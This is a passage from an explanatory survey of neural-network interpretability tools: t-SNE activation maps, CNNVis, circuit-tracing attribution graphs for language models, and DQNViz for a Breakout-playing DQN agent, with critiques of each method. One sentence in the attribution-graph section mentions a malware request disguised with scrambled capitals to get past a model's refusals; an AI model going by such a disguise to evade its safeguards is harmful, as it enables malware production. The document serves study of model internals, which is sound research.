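Their main discovery was that nearly every digit in SVHN formed two clusters instead of one. By selecting points, they found that one cluster held dark digits on light backgrounds and the other held light digits on dark backgrounds. This difference doesn't affect which digit an image shows, so they predicted that removing it would help classification.

They blurred each image slightly and replaced each pixel with its gradient magnitude, an estimate of how sharply brightness changed there, which Tzeng and Ma had also used. This turns both a dark 3 and a light 3 into bright outlines. After retraining on these images, the plain network's accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points (1,030 more test images classified correctly) and the convolutional network's by 0.65 points (169 more). The double clusters disappeared from the maps.

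This does test an observation made by eye, and the plain network's gain is large. The smaller gain could partly be luck, since Rauber and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. The processing also removed colour and evened out the lighting, so the gain may not come only from merging light and dark digits. Researchers already knew that evening out local contrast sometimes helped on this dataset.

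On their project page, Rauber and colleagues describe the split as something useless that the network had learned. The split may instead have already been present in the raw pixels, where a picture and its negative are very far apart. A network that never quite brought them together would produce the same map.

### A map of neurons

The second kind of map has a point for each neuron. Rauber and colleagues measured how strongly the activations of two neurons correlate over the test images and defined their dissimilarity as

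$$d_{ij} = 1 - |r_{ij}|$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation, between −1 and 1. Two neurons that always rise together have a dissimilarity of zero. So do two neurons where one always rises as the other falls, because either one's activation predicts the other's. They projected these values with multidimensional scaling instead of t-SNE.

Rauber and colleagues then coloured the neurons by how well each one distinguished handwritten 8s from other digits. The best neurons were scattered over the map before training and close together after it, and the same happened for the other digits. The method partly produces this grouping, since neurons whose activations all change when an 8 appears will tend to correlate. In the network for house numbers, one neuron was active mainly for 3s on light backgrounds, which matched one of the two clusters of 3s. It also responded to a 5 that looked like a 3.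 They did not switch the neuron off to see whether the network then missed those 3s.

Pezzotti and colleagues point out a more basic restriction: the method covers only fully connected layers, but most layers in a convolutional network are convolutional. DeepEyes extended the maps to those layers by plotting small patches of images instead of whole images.

### What t-SNE preserves and what it distorts

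The first step of t-SNE, described earlier, turns the distances between activations into similarities. Van der Maaten and Hinton, who published the method in 2008, combine the two directions into one similarity $p_{ij}$ for each pair of points. They also give each pair a similarity on the map, $q_{ij}$, which is proportional to $1/(1+\text{distance}^2)$. The program then moves the points around to make this sum as small as possible:

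$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The sum is zero if the two sets of similarities match exactly. A pair of close neighbours placed far apart adds a lot, such as 0.23 when $p$ = 0.1 and $q$ = 0.01. A pair with $p$ near zero adds almost nothing wherever its points are, and putting them too close raises the sum only indirectly, because all the $q$ values must add up to 1. The map is therefore much better at keeping neighbours together than at showing how far apart other points are.

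Gaps also grow in the map because the two similarities have different formulas. If two images are at distances of σ and 3σ from a third, where σ is the width of the third image's neighbourhood, their similarities to it differ by a factor of about 55. If the map shows the nearer image at a distance of 1, it must place the other at about 10.4 to give the same ratio, so a threefold difference in distance becomes about tenfold.

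The sizes of clusters are also unreliable, because a tight cluster and a loose one can look the same size. t-SNE sets σ separately for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. If all the distances inside a well-separated cluster were ten times larger, σ would be too, and the similarities would not change.

Rauber and colleagues made this mistake. They mapped the digits at each of four layers, joined each image's positions into a trail, and concluded from the picture that some clusters became more compact in later layers and moved away from the others. That may be true, but t-SNE can't show it. They needed to compare distances between the activations themselves.

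Rauber and colleagues warn that a different random starting arrangement might not produce the same outliers. They advise users to measure the quality of a map, both overall and in each part, and to ignore the parts that score badly. But they go too far in adding that the patterns in a high-quality map are really in the data. The maps that Bergam and colleagues constructed would score well on a measure that checks only neighbours, yet they show clear gaps where the data has almost none. It also helps to run t-SNE with several starting arrangements and perplexities, and to count same-class neighbours in the original activations as well as on the map. Poor separation on a map doesn't prove that the classes are hard to tell apart, as Rauber and colleagues note. The best safeguard is to make a prediction from the map and test it on the network, as they did with the house numbers.

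### How CNNVis groups neurons and connections

Liu and colleagues developed CNNVis over a year with six deep learning researchers, three of whom co-authored the paper. The program first groups a network's layers, starting a new group after each pooling layer, and shows one representative layer from each group. The user can expand a group to see its other layers.

Next it groups the neurons within a layer. For each neuron it calculates the average activation on each class of training image, so with ten classes every neuron has a list of ten numbers. A standard clustering algorithm puts neurons with similar lists together. A neuron that responds to wheels and one that responds to windscreens might both have high averages for cars and trucks, and so end up in the same group. Users can drag a neuron to another group if they disagree with the grouping. Pezzotti and colleagues object that the groups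 give the user little information in early layers, where neurons detect simple patterns that occur in many classes.

Each group appears as a large rectangle packed with small pictures. For every neuron, CNNVis finds the five image patches that activate it most and displays the top one, at a size that reflects the neuron's importance. The user can choose how to measure importance, for example by average activation. The best algorithm for packing rectangles of different sizes into the smallest space took less than a tenth of a second for 15 rectangles but over an hour for 25, so CNNVis splits a large group into small ones, gives each an area and packs them separately.

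The user can switch from pictures to a grid of colours with a row for each neuron and a column for each class. The columns stay in the same order everywhere so that the user can compare groups. The program arranges the rows so that neighbouring rows are as similar as possible, which makes neurons with the same pattern form visible blocks. Finding the best arrangement exactly takes on the order of $2^N N^2$ steps for N neurons, which is about 400 million for 20 neurons and too many to compute for 100, so here too the program divides large groups.

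It averages the positive weights between two groups separately from the negative ones, because in a single average, weights of 2 and −2 would cancel and look like no connection. It then takes the strongest remaining connection, collects others of similar strength and looks for biclusters, which are sets of input and output groups where every input group connects to every output group. It draws all the lines of a bicluster through one small rectangle, so three groups connected to four need seven lines instead of 12. Green lines show positive weights and red lines show negative ones. It hides weak connections unless the user asks for them.

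The experts wanted to see large weights because they thought these had the most effect. But as Tzeng and Ma had noticed, a weight's effect also depends on the values that pass through it, which the lines in CNNVis don't reflect.

### Three case studies with one classifier

All three main studies started from a network with ten convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested on 10,000. In one study, an expert changed the number of layers or neurons per layer and used CNNVis to investigate why the results differed.

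| Network | Test error |
|---|---|
| Original, 10 convolutional layers | 11.33% |
| 7 convolutional layers | 11.94% |
| 20 convolutional layers | 14.77% |
| A quarter of the neurons | 17.39% |
| Half the neurons | 12.61% |
| Twice the neurons | 11.47% |
| Four times the neurons | 12.33% |

In the last layers of the shallow network, the expert found more groups that mixed trucks with cars. The network with a quarter of the neurons also had mixed groups. In the deep network, several consecutive layers had almost only positive weights. Because their inputs came from ReLUs and were never negative, their sums were mostly positive, and the next ReLU left most of them unchanged. Such layers do little more than a single weighted sum would, and the expert concluded that they were redundant. The network with half as many layers did better, which fits this explanation, although very deep networks can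 also be hard to train for other reasons.

In the widest network, many first-layer neurons had nearly identical activations. The expert linked this to overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training images. In *Interactive Demo* (2016), Liu, Shi and colleagues describe a companion study that casts doubt on that link. They made a small digit classifier four times wider and again found near-identical neurons. Its error stayed at 0.87% and its loss on test images fell slightly, so duplicate neurons may be redundant without being a sign of overfitting.

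In the second case, an expert had changed the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and the network stopped improving while it was still far from accurate. CNNVis showed that the weights were barely changing in most layers, that most of them were negative, and that more and more neurons had zero activation in the higher layers. Training had stalled because negative weights on non-negative inputs give negative sums, ReLU turns those into zero, and a neuron stuck at zero gets no updates to its weights.

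The expert added batch normalization, which recentres and rescales each neuron's sums over a batch of training images so that the sums are no longer mostly negative. The network then trained and reached an error of 9.43%. This supports the diagnosis, but batch normalization helps with many training problems, so it would probably have been worth trying without a diagnosis. Liu and colleagues also don't report adding it to the original network, so we can't tell whether the new loss function contributed to the improvement on 11.33%. A printed count of inactive neurons in each layer could have revealed the same fault. The expert had spent a long time printing debugging information without finding it, perhaps because he didn't know which numbers to print.

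*Interactive Demo* describes the third case, which has the best evidence. An expert who wanted to improve the original network noticed an unusual drop in the size of the weight changes in the third group of layers. Two groups of neurons there had no visible connections to others, and some of their neurons were inactive for every class. He replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small number instead of setting them to zero, so that these neurons could still learn.

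Liu and colleagues trained each version five times. All six multipliers from 0.01 to 0.24 reduced the average error, and the best, 0.15, lowered it from 11.45% to 10.07%. Training failed at 0.25 and 0.3. The change affects every neuron in the network, so the improvement doesn't show that the inactive neurons caused the higher error. The original network's error had a standard deviation of 0.33 points between runs, so its 0.14-point lead in the table above over the network with twice the neurons is not meaningful, and its lead over the shallow network is uncertain.

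None of these studies compared people using CNNVis with people using ordinary tools. The experts needed one or two hours to learn it, and two of them at first mistook a group of neurons for a single neuron. Liu and colleagues say the colour grids become hard to use with more than about 100 classes. Pezzotti and colleagues add that CNNVis needs hours of preprocessing, so it can't follow a network during training.

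### Attribution graphs for language models

Some later tools for language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, also draw a network as a graph of grouped parts, but on a much larger scale. These models alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and layers of ordinary neurons, which process it at each position. Grouping the neurons directly would not work well because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

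In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced a model's neurons before diagramming its computation. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the neuron layers using "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital". The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average. When it replaced the neurons, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts.

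To explain the answer to one prompt, they correct the transcoder's mistakes by adding "error nodes" for whatever it failed to reproduce. They also fix the attention patterns at the values the model had used. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all direct paths from it to the target. This multiplication follows from Tzeng and Ma's argument, and the values of the lines entering a feature add up to its input.

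A short prompt can produce millions of lines, so the program has to remove most of them. It takes the absolute size of each line and divides it by the total entering the same node, much as Garson's formula does. Unlike that formula, it continues to the output, multiplying the shares along every path and adding up the paths. If N is the table of shares, the total influence of each node on every other is

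$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots$$

where the first term counts direct connections, the second counts paths of two steps, and so on. A feature that provides 60% of another's input, which in turn provides half of the output's, has an influence of 0.3 along that path. The program then keeps the most influential nodes and lines. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for example, keeps the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the output and the lines that account for 95%. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55 by pruning harder, while their score for how much of the computation it explained fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

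Researchers group features by hand in an interactive display. They click on a feature to see which texts activate it and what it connects to, then combine features with the same role into a "supernode". In one example, the model had to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already given. Three features responded to "digital" in different contexts, but the researchers merged them because only the word's first letter mattered here. The grouped graph had paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to the answer, "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues also tried automatic clustering, but no single method produced all the groups they needed.

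They tested the graphs by changing features in the original model, so the evidence is stronger than for most of CNNVis's findings. For example, reversing the "Digital" and "Analytics" groups weakened the features for an answer starting with "DA". Across pairs of features, the first feature's influence on the second in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. But predictions became much worse several layers further on. In many of the group tests, they also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, which makes the graphs look more accurate than they are.

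Fixing the attention patterns causes the most serious gap. In one example, a model answered "B", for 1945, to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature marking the correct option but couldn't explain how the model identified that option, because attention had done so. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Error nodes are another problem, since nobody can interpret them or trace them further back. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when the model's answer depends on those features having been switched off.

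Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a review by researchers from several organisations that describes two more limits. A graph covers one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. Transcoders can break up geometric patterns in a model's representations. Other research suggests that models place numbers along a helix and add by something like trigonometry, but the graphs show separate features for particular combinations of digits.

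Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library and a public website, Neuronpedia, where users had made over 7,000 graphs by the time of the review. *CLT-Forge* (2026) has a simpler interface that lets users group features and change a whole group at once. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies circuit tracing to a model that takes pictures and text, and still relies on human experts to work out the final diagram.

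Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) say in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that this manual work can take one to two hours per graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates it by testing how features respond to related prompts. Patel and colleagues instead give a language model short descriptions of the features and ask it to group them, which costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one.

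They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had grouped. Another model was given a description of a group and had to pick which of ten features belonged to it. It was right 67% of the time for the human groups and 81–83% for automatic groups of similar size. This test favours the automatic method because that method had formed its groups from the same kind of descriptions. When the model had to recognise texts that activated a group, it scored about 82% for both human and automatic groups.

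The automatic method found a group for the unstated middle step in 97 of 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the middle step is Texas. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to show the known steps. The method also ignores where features are in the network and how they connect, although people use both when they group features by hand.

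Patel and colleagues also processed 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model select the ten most interesting graphs, and judged two of them worth presenting. In one, the text described a highway following "the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. When allowed to continue, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", and they suggest that it had planned to mention the river. They report no test in which they suppressed the river features. Because "North Fork" is a common name for a river, these features could have helped to predict "Fork" without any plan for the words after it.

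## How DQNViz records and displays an agent's training

CNNVis and the maps by Rauber and colleagues show how a network responds to a fixed set of images. But an agent that learns by playing a game learns from its own moves, so the data change as it improves, and a fault may appear only over a long run of moves. *DQNViz* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2018) presents a visual analytics system that follows one kind of agent, a deep Q-network (DQN), through its training, focusing on the Atari game Breakout. Gou, Yang and Zhang applied for a patent on the system for the payment company Visa (*Method, System, and Computer Program Product for Implementing Reinforcement Learning*, 2019), and the patent granted in 2023 describes the system at length.

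### Learning to play Breakout

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, at each step and chooses an action. The environment, here the game, returns a reward and the next state. The agent has to learn from the rewards alone which actions lead to a high total.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. When the ball hits a brick, the brick disappears and the player earns 1 point if it was in the bottom two rows, 4 if it was in the middle two or 7 if it was in the top two. If the ball gets past the paddle, the player loses one of five lives.

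The program stores the agent's four actions as numbers: 0 for doing nothing, 1 for firing the ball into play, 2 for moving right and 3 for moving left. The patent swaps 2 and 3 in some places, but Wang and colleagues use this order in their slides, as do *IxDRL* (2023) and *QnRL* (2026), whose agents play the same game.

A state consists of the four most recent screens, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. A single screen would not show which way the ball is moving. Four screens contain 28,224 pixels with 256 possible shades each, so the number of possible states has about 68,000 digits. Most of these states would look like noise and never occur in the game, but the rest are still far too many to list in a table.

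Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, used a neural network instead of a table. Their deep Q-network takes in a state and estimates, for each possible action, the future reward the agent can expect. Later rewards count for less, because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, for example, 7 points that arrive 50 steps from now count as 4.2. The value of an action is then the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. This is the Bellman equation:

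$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

Here $s_t$, $a_t$ and $r_t$ are the state, action and reward at step $t$. An untrained network's estimates don't satisfy the equation, and training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the two sides.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the network estimates 2 for moving left in the current state. The agent moves left, and the ball hits a brick in a middle row, for 4 points. In the next state, the estimates for the four actions are 1.5, 1, 2 and 3. The target is 4 + 0.9 × 3 = 6.7, so the estimate was 4.7 too low. The loss is half the square of 4.7, about 11. Back-propagation changes the weights to raise the estimate towards 6.7. If one update closes a tenth of the gap, the new estimate is 2.47. The other three actions don't count towards the loss, because the agent didn't try them. If the game had ended with this move, there would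 be no next state and the target would be just 4.

The agent earned those 4 points by sending the ball upwards many steps earlier, not by moving left. Once the state just before a hit has a high value, the state before that gets a higher target too, and repeated updates carry the credit back to the moment the paddle met the ball.

### The four stages of a training step

The patent divides training into four stages: predict, act, observe and learn. In the predict stage, the network estimates the value of each action from the four latest screens, and the agent chooses the action with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks an action at random instead, because an agent that always followed its poor early estimates might never discover anything better. The probability of a random choice, called the random rate (ε), starts at 1, falls to 0.1 over the first million steps and stays there.

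In the act stage, the game carries out the action and returns the reward, the next screen and a flag showing whether the game has ended. The new screen replaces the oldest of the four screens in the state. The observe stage stores the state, action, reward, end flag and next state as one step in a memory called experience replay, which keeps only the last million steps.

The learn stage draws random steps from this memory and updates the weights as in the example above. It can run at every step or less often, such as every fourth step. Random sampling helps because consecutive states are nearly identical. If the agent trained only on its latest moves, it would adjust to hundreds of similar states in a row, which could make its estimates for other parts of the game less accurate.

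The target of 6.7 is also a problem because it depends on the network's own estimates for the next state. The current and next states share most of their pixels, so raising the estimate for one usually raises it for the other, and the target moves away as the network approaches it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method's central difficulty as "bootstrapping with a moving neural approximator". A DQN therefore calculates its targets with a copy of the network, called the target network. The copy's weights stay the same until the program refreshes them, which it does every 1,000 steps in the patent's example.

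One formula in the patent compares the target with the highest of the four estimates. After a random move, that would usually be the wrong estimate to use, because the reward followed a different action.

### Maps of a finished agent

Two years before DQNViz, *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) examined trained DQNs with the kind of map that Rauber and colleagues made for images. Zahavy and colleagues trained an agent, let it play, and recorded 120,000 game states along with the activations of the 512 neurons in the network's last hidden layer. They reduced each state's 512 activations to 50 values with principal component analysis, then mapped the states with t-SNE.

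The user could colour the points by the network's estimate of future reward, by time, or by features the researchers had programmed for each game, such as the position of the ball or the number of missing bricks. Clicking on a point brought up its screen and a saliency map, an image marking the input pixels to which a neuron or output is most sensitive. Sensitivity here meant the derivative of the network's output with respect to each pixel. Two buttons let the user step backwards and forwards through the game.

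For Breakout, the map showed that the agent first dug a tunnel through the left side of the wall, then kept the ball bouncing above the bricks, where it scores quickly and can't fall past the paddle. The digging states formed three clusters, separated by the ball's position and direction, and the agent didn't leave them until the tunnel was complete. The network's estimates rose as the tunnel got deeper.

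The map also showed that when few bricks were left, the agent returned to the same states again and again while the ball bounced in a fixed loop without hitting anything. Saliency maps showed that the score digits at the top of the screen affected the network's estimates, which suggested another fault. When a player clears the wall, a second one appears, and only the score distinguishes it from the first. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that this was why the best agents of the time stopped at around 450 points, roughly the value of one wall. They proposed training an agent without the score pixels but don't report having done it.

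In a longer version of the paper, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) automated the grouping. Their algorithm assigned each state to a cluster using that state and the ones just before and after it, then linked the clusters with arrows labelled with the probability of each transition. For Breakout, it recovered most of the structure they had found by hand. None of 10,000 models with random clusters scored better, but random clusters are easy to beat. The algorithm also used positions on the t-SNE map, so false gaps in the map could produce false divisions between clusters.

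All these maps describe an agent after training. They can't show when it began to dig tunnels, or whether it played differently halfway through training. The agent's moves are also hard to follow on them, since a single game becomes a path that jumps back and forth between clusters.

### What DQNViz records

Wang and colleagues describe DQN training as "blind". Developers usually had summary figures such as the average reward, but little idea of how the agent was playing. In their slides, Wang and colleagues ask which strategies the agent learns, when it learns them and which part of the network is responsible.

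The agent in the patent's main example trains for 200 epochs. Each epoch has 250,000 training steps followed by 25,000 testing steps. The replay memory holds the training steps of the last four epochs, one million in total. During testing, the network's weights don't change, and the agent moves at random 5% of the time, or about 1,250 times per epoch. DQNViz records eight kinds of data at every testing step.

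| Data | Values |
|---|---|
| Action | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
| Reward | 0, 1, 4 or 7 |
| Screen | 84 × 84 shades of grey, from 0 to 255 |
| Lives left | 5 to 1 |
| End of game | Yes or no |
| Random move | Yes or no |
| q | The network's estimate for the current action |
| q<sub>t</sub> | The target value for the current action |

This adds up to 5 million steps. Watching them at 15 moves a second would take nearly four days, and displaying the game also slows training. The screens take up by far the most space, about 35 gigabytes at one byte per pixel. To save space, the program stores the opening screen in full and, for each later screen, only the pixels that differ from it. This works well for the background, which never changes, but saves less as the bricks disappear.

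Recording only the testing steps makes epochs comparable, because every test has the same number of steps and random rate, but it leaves out the experience the agent learned from. If the agent suddenly gets worse, a user can see how its play changed from one test to the next but can't look up the training moves in between or see which of them the program drew from the replay memory.

### From the whole run to one epoch

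The statistics view lets the user judge how training went overall and choose an epoch to examine. Its horizontal axis covers all 200 epochs. Five small line charts show the average reward per game, the number of games, the average q value, the loss and the number of "bouncing" patterns, in which the ball repeatedly hits the top two rows. The user can replace these with other measures, such as the highest reward in any game. Two stacked area charts show each action's share of the moves and the shares of rewards worth 1, 4 and 7 points.

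In the patent's example, the average reward rose and the number of games fell. These trends are related because an agent that survives longer has more time to score in each game and plays fewer games in an epoch's fixed 25,000 testing steps.

The shares of 4-point and 7-point rewards also rose, which the patent describes as a sign of a better model. It probably is, but it doesn't show that the agent learned to prefer valuable bricks. The ball has to get through the lower rows to reach the upper ones, so any agent that keeps it in play longer will hit more of the upper rows. Zahavy and colleagues' agents were trained with every reward above 1 reduced to 1, so a 7-point brick counted the same as a 1-point brick. The shares of the four actions never settled into a stable pattern.

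When the user hovers over an epoch in any chart, a dashed line marks the same epoch in the other charts, small labels show the values, and the epoch view updates to match. In epoch 37, for example, the mix of rewards departed from the trend, so the user had reason to look more closely at the agent's moves in that epoch.

The epoch view helps the user compare the complete games within an epoch, which the patent calls episodes, and pick out unusual ones. Pie charts show the mix of actions and rewards over all 25,000 steps. The stacked bars beside them, one for each game, are sorted from largest total to smallest. Hovering over a pie slice, such as the one for doing nothing, highlights the matching part of every bar, so the user can see whether a few games account for most of that slice.

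In epoch 120, the agent moved left more often than right. The two counts need not match, because moving left has no effect when the paddle is already at the left edge of the screen. Two of the games had similar mixes of rewards but different mixes of actions. The bars don't show why, because they leave out the order of the moves. For example, a sweep ("left, left, right, right") and a jitter ("left, right, left, right") produce the same bar.

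### Fitting a game into one line

The trajectory view restores the order of the steps to show how the agent moved. It draws each game in the selected epoch as a separate line. If an epoch has 20 games, the average game lasts 1,250 steps, and drawing each step as a circle five pixels wide would make the line 6,250 pixels long, wider than most screens. The designers wanted to fit in every game, show movement patterns, and let the user add the other recorded data.

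Their simplest design was a straight line with a coloured circle for each action and a black outline for actions that earned a reward. It took up too much room and didn't show how the paddle moved. A variant joined repeated actions into a single stroke, so a long run of doing nothing became one bar. This made repetition easy to spot but still didn't show movement. They also tried winding the line into a round or rectangular spiral. A whole game fits into a spiral, but games of different lengths produce spirals of different sizes, which are hard to pack together on a screen.

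The next design plotted the paddle's position over time, which runs from left to right. The height of the curve is the paddle's distance from the right edge of the game screen, so the curve rises when the paddle moves left. The program estimates the position from the actions alone. The paddle always starts in the same place, roughly five moves from the left edge and three from the right.

One example sequence in the slides is 0000012222333312312311000. The curve starts at 3 and stays flat for the first six actions, as the agent does nothing five times and then fires. Four right moves follow. The first three take the curve down to 2, 1 and 0, and the fourth has no effect. Four left moves then bring it up to 4. Over the next six actions (fire, right, left, fire, right, left), it zigzags between 4 and 3, then stays flat. A user can recognise the sweep and the zigzag at a glance, which is hard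 to do from the digits.

The user can also compress the curve horizontally to fit a long game across the screen. Repeated switching between left and right is still recognisable as a dense band of zigzags, and the user can stretch any part of the curve to read single moves.

A flat stretch of the curve doesn't show which action the agent chose. When the paddle rests at the left edge, the agent could be doing nothing, firing, or still trying to move left. The final design therefore draws the coloured circles and strokes on top of the curve to show both the paddle's position and the chosen action.

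Users can add the other data with checkboxes. Coloured bars behind the curve mark random moves and rewards of 1, 4 or 7 points. A grey bar marks a lost life, with a small red rectangle for each life left, so a grey bar without rectangles marks the end of the game. The q and q<sub>t</sub> values appear as transparent areas in the background. Clicking on a move plays the recorded screens around it as a short video, so users can see what a zigzag means. The program can also cut the games into short runs of consecutive steps, called segments, and group similar segments or search for a given pattern.

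Estimating the paddle's position from the actions seems an unnecessary risk. The figures of five and three moves are only approximate, so the curve can drift from the paddle's real position until a long run of moves in one direction brings both to an edge. Zahavy and colleagues took the position directly from the screens, which DQNViz also had.

The design also relies on an agent that moves along a single line. In a maze, the height of one curve couldn't represent both coordinates of the player. Saldanha and colleagues (2019), in *ReLVis*, criticise DQNViz for being specialised to one environment with a few separate actions. Calling it specialised to one environment is a little harsh, because the patent also shows the statistics, epoch and trajectory views for Pong, where the paddle moves up and down and the agent has six actions. The patent describes Space Invaders as another suitable game,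 but games with complicated scenes, such as Montezuma's Revenge, as likely to be difficult.

### What the network responds to in a segment

When the user selects part of a line, the segment view shows which parts of the screen the network responded to during those moves. In the patent's example, the user selects steps 263 to 485 of a game in epoch 120, in which the agent digs a tunnel. The network has three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 64 filters. For each filter, the program finds the state in the segment that activates that filter most. It then makes a saliency map for that state with guided backpropagation, which traces the activation back to the input pixels.

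Three linked displays present the results. The largest has a row for each segment, with a bar for each filter, coloured by layer. A bar's height depends on how many pixels are marked in the filter's saliency map, and curves connect the bars for the same filter in different rows. The rows can show different segments from the same epoch, which lets the user check whether a filter that responds to the ball in one situation also does so in another. They can also show the same segment processed with the weights from different epochs, such as 1, 10 and 120, which is the most direct way in DQNViz to see how the network itself changed during training.

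A projection of the saliency maps, made with principal component analysis, appears beside the bars and shows each filter as a point. The last display shows four average screens. The first is the average of the first screens of all the states in the segment, the second is the average of the second screens, and so on. When the user draws a loop around a group of filters in the projection, the average screens highlight the pixels marked by any of them. In the tunnel segment, two groups marked the bricks at the left and right corners. Clicking on a single filter plays the four screens of the state that activates it most strongly, with the saliency map on top.

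Each bar's height is a count of pixels, so it measures area, although the patent describes it as showing how strongly a filter responds. Neurons in later layers receive input from larger patches of the screen, which in the standard DQN design are 8 pixels wide for the first layer and 36 for the third. Third-layer bars will therefore tend to be taller even if those filters respond no more strongly. Comparing one filter across rows avoids this problem.

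The average screens require more careful interpretation, because each saliency map comes from a single state and different filters may peak hundreds of steps apart. If the marked pixels together trace a long path of the ball, that path may combine many moments, even though the network receives at most four screens at once.

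## What DQNViz found in the agent's play, and its test of fewer random moves

A user can spot a zigzag in one of DQNViz's curves by eye, but 200 epochs of 25,000 steps are too many to inspect this way. DQNViz therefore also treats a game as two strings of digits, one for the actions and one for the rewards, and searches them for patterns.

### Searching a game as text

The searches use regular expressions, a notation programmers use to find patterns in text. A plus sign after a digit means one or more copies of it. An asterisk means any number of copies, including none, and `{5,}` means at least five repeats of whatever comes before it. The patent on DQNViz gives four patterns:

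| Pattern | String | Expression | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating | Actions | `0{30,}` | Doing nothing at least 30 times in a row |
| Hesitating | Actions | `(20*30*){5,}` | Switching between right and left at least five times, with or without pauses |
| Digging | Rewards | `10+10+40+40+70+70+` | Two hits in each pair of rows, from the bottom up |
| Bouncing | Rewards | `(70+){5,}` | At least five hits in a row on the top two rows |

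Suppose the action string is 0000123203023232003, where 2 is a move to the right and 3 a move to the left. It starts with four zeros, far fewer than the 30 needed for repeating. After the 1, which fires the ball, the string divides into 23, 2030, 23, 23 and 2003. Each piece is a 2 followed by a 3, with any number of zeros after either digit. The search finds five such pieces in a row, so it marks them as hesitating.

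The zeros in a reward string are steps in which the ball travels without hitting a brick. Wang and colleagues give the example 100000004000000400000700, in which the ball hits one brick in the bottom rows, two in the middle and one at the top. The digging expression doesn't match this string because it requires two hits at each level. The patent also has a looser version, `10+40+40+70+`, which does match, so how much digging a user finds depends on how strictly the user defines it.

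The expressions are also literal. In another sample game from the slides, the agent repeatedly moves left twice, then right twice (33223322...). Most people would call that hesitating, but the printed expression misses it because it allows only one 2 before each 3. Changing it to `(2+0*3+0*){5,}` would catch this case, but would also count long sweeps across the screen as hesitation.

The reward patterns have a similar weakness, since the string doesn't record where the ball is. The bouncing pattern is meant to find times when the ball is trapped above the wall, but the expression doesn't limit the number of zeros between hits. So it would also match five hits on the top rows from below, with the ball returning to the paddle each time. It would be safer to watch a few of the recorded videos before relying on the counts.

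### Grouping similar segments

To write an expression, the user has to know what to look for. DQNViz helps by cutting the games into segments of, for example, 100 steps and grouping segments in which the paddle moved in similar ways. At that length, an epoch's 25,000 testing steps give about 250 segments.

Each segment becomes a list of paddle positions, measured from the right edge. Comparing two lists step by step would make the same movement look different if it started slightly later. The lists 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 both show the paddle moving to the right edge, but they differ by 1 at three of the five steps. DQNViz uses dynamic time warping, which can match one step in a list with several in the other. If $x_i$ and $y_j$ are positions in the two lists, the method fills in a table using

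$$D(i,j) = |x_i - y_j| + \min\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

and the last entry is the dissimilarity of the two segments. In the example, the first 3 matches both 3s in the other list, the final zeros match in the same way, and the dissimilarity is zero.

The program does this for every pair of segments, about 31,000 pairs per epoch. It then puts each segment in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups, producing a tree diagram. When the user selects a branch, the trajectory view highlights its segments. The user can then watch them, name the pattern and write an expression to find it in other epochs.

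The method compares positions, so it separates identical movements made in different places. A paddle that jitters near the left edge (4, 3, 4, 3) has a dissimilarity of 12 from one that jitters at the right edge (1, 0, 1, 0), but only 2 from one that stands still at 3. A user looking for hesitation might therefore find it spread over several branches, mixed with segments where the paddle barely moved. Comparing changes in position instead would avoid this.

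Later work has tried to sort behaviour with less guidance from the user. In *Use Bag-of-Patterns Approach to Explore Learned Behaviors of Reinforcement Learning*, Alicioglu and Sun divide an agent's behaviours into frequent and rare ones, and into rewarded and unrewarded ones. This could reveal rare habits that users wouldn't think to search for.

### What the agent did in epochs 37 and 120

In the patent's example, the number of bouncing patterns rose over training. In epoch 37, which had an odd mix of rewards, the agent often hesitated and stood still. The rewards recovered in the next epoch. The patent attributes the bad epoch to poor network weights, but this explains little, because the weights determine how the agent plays.

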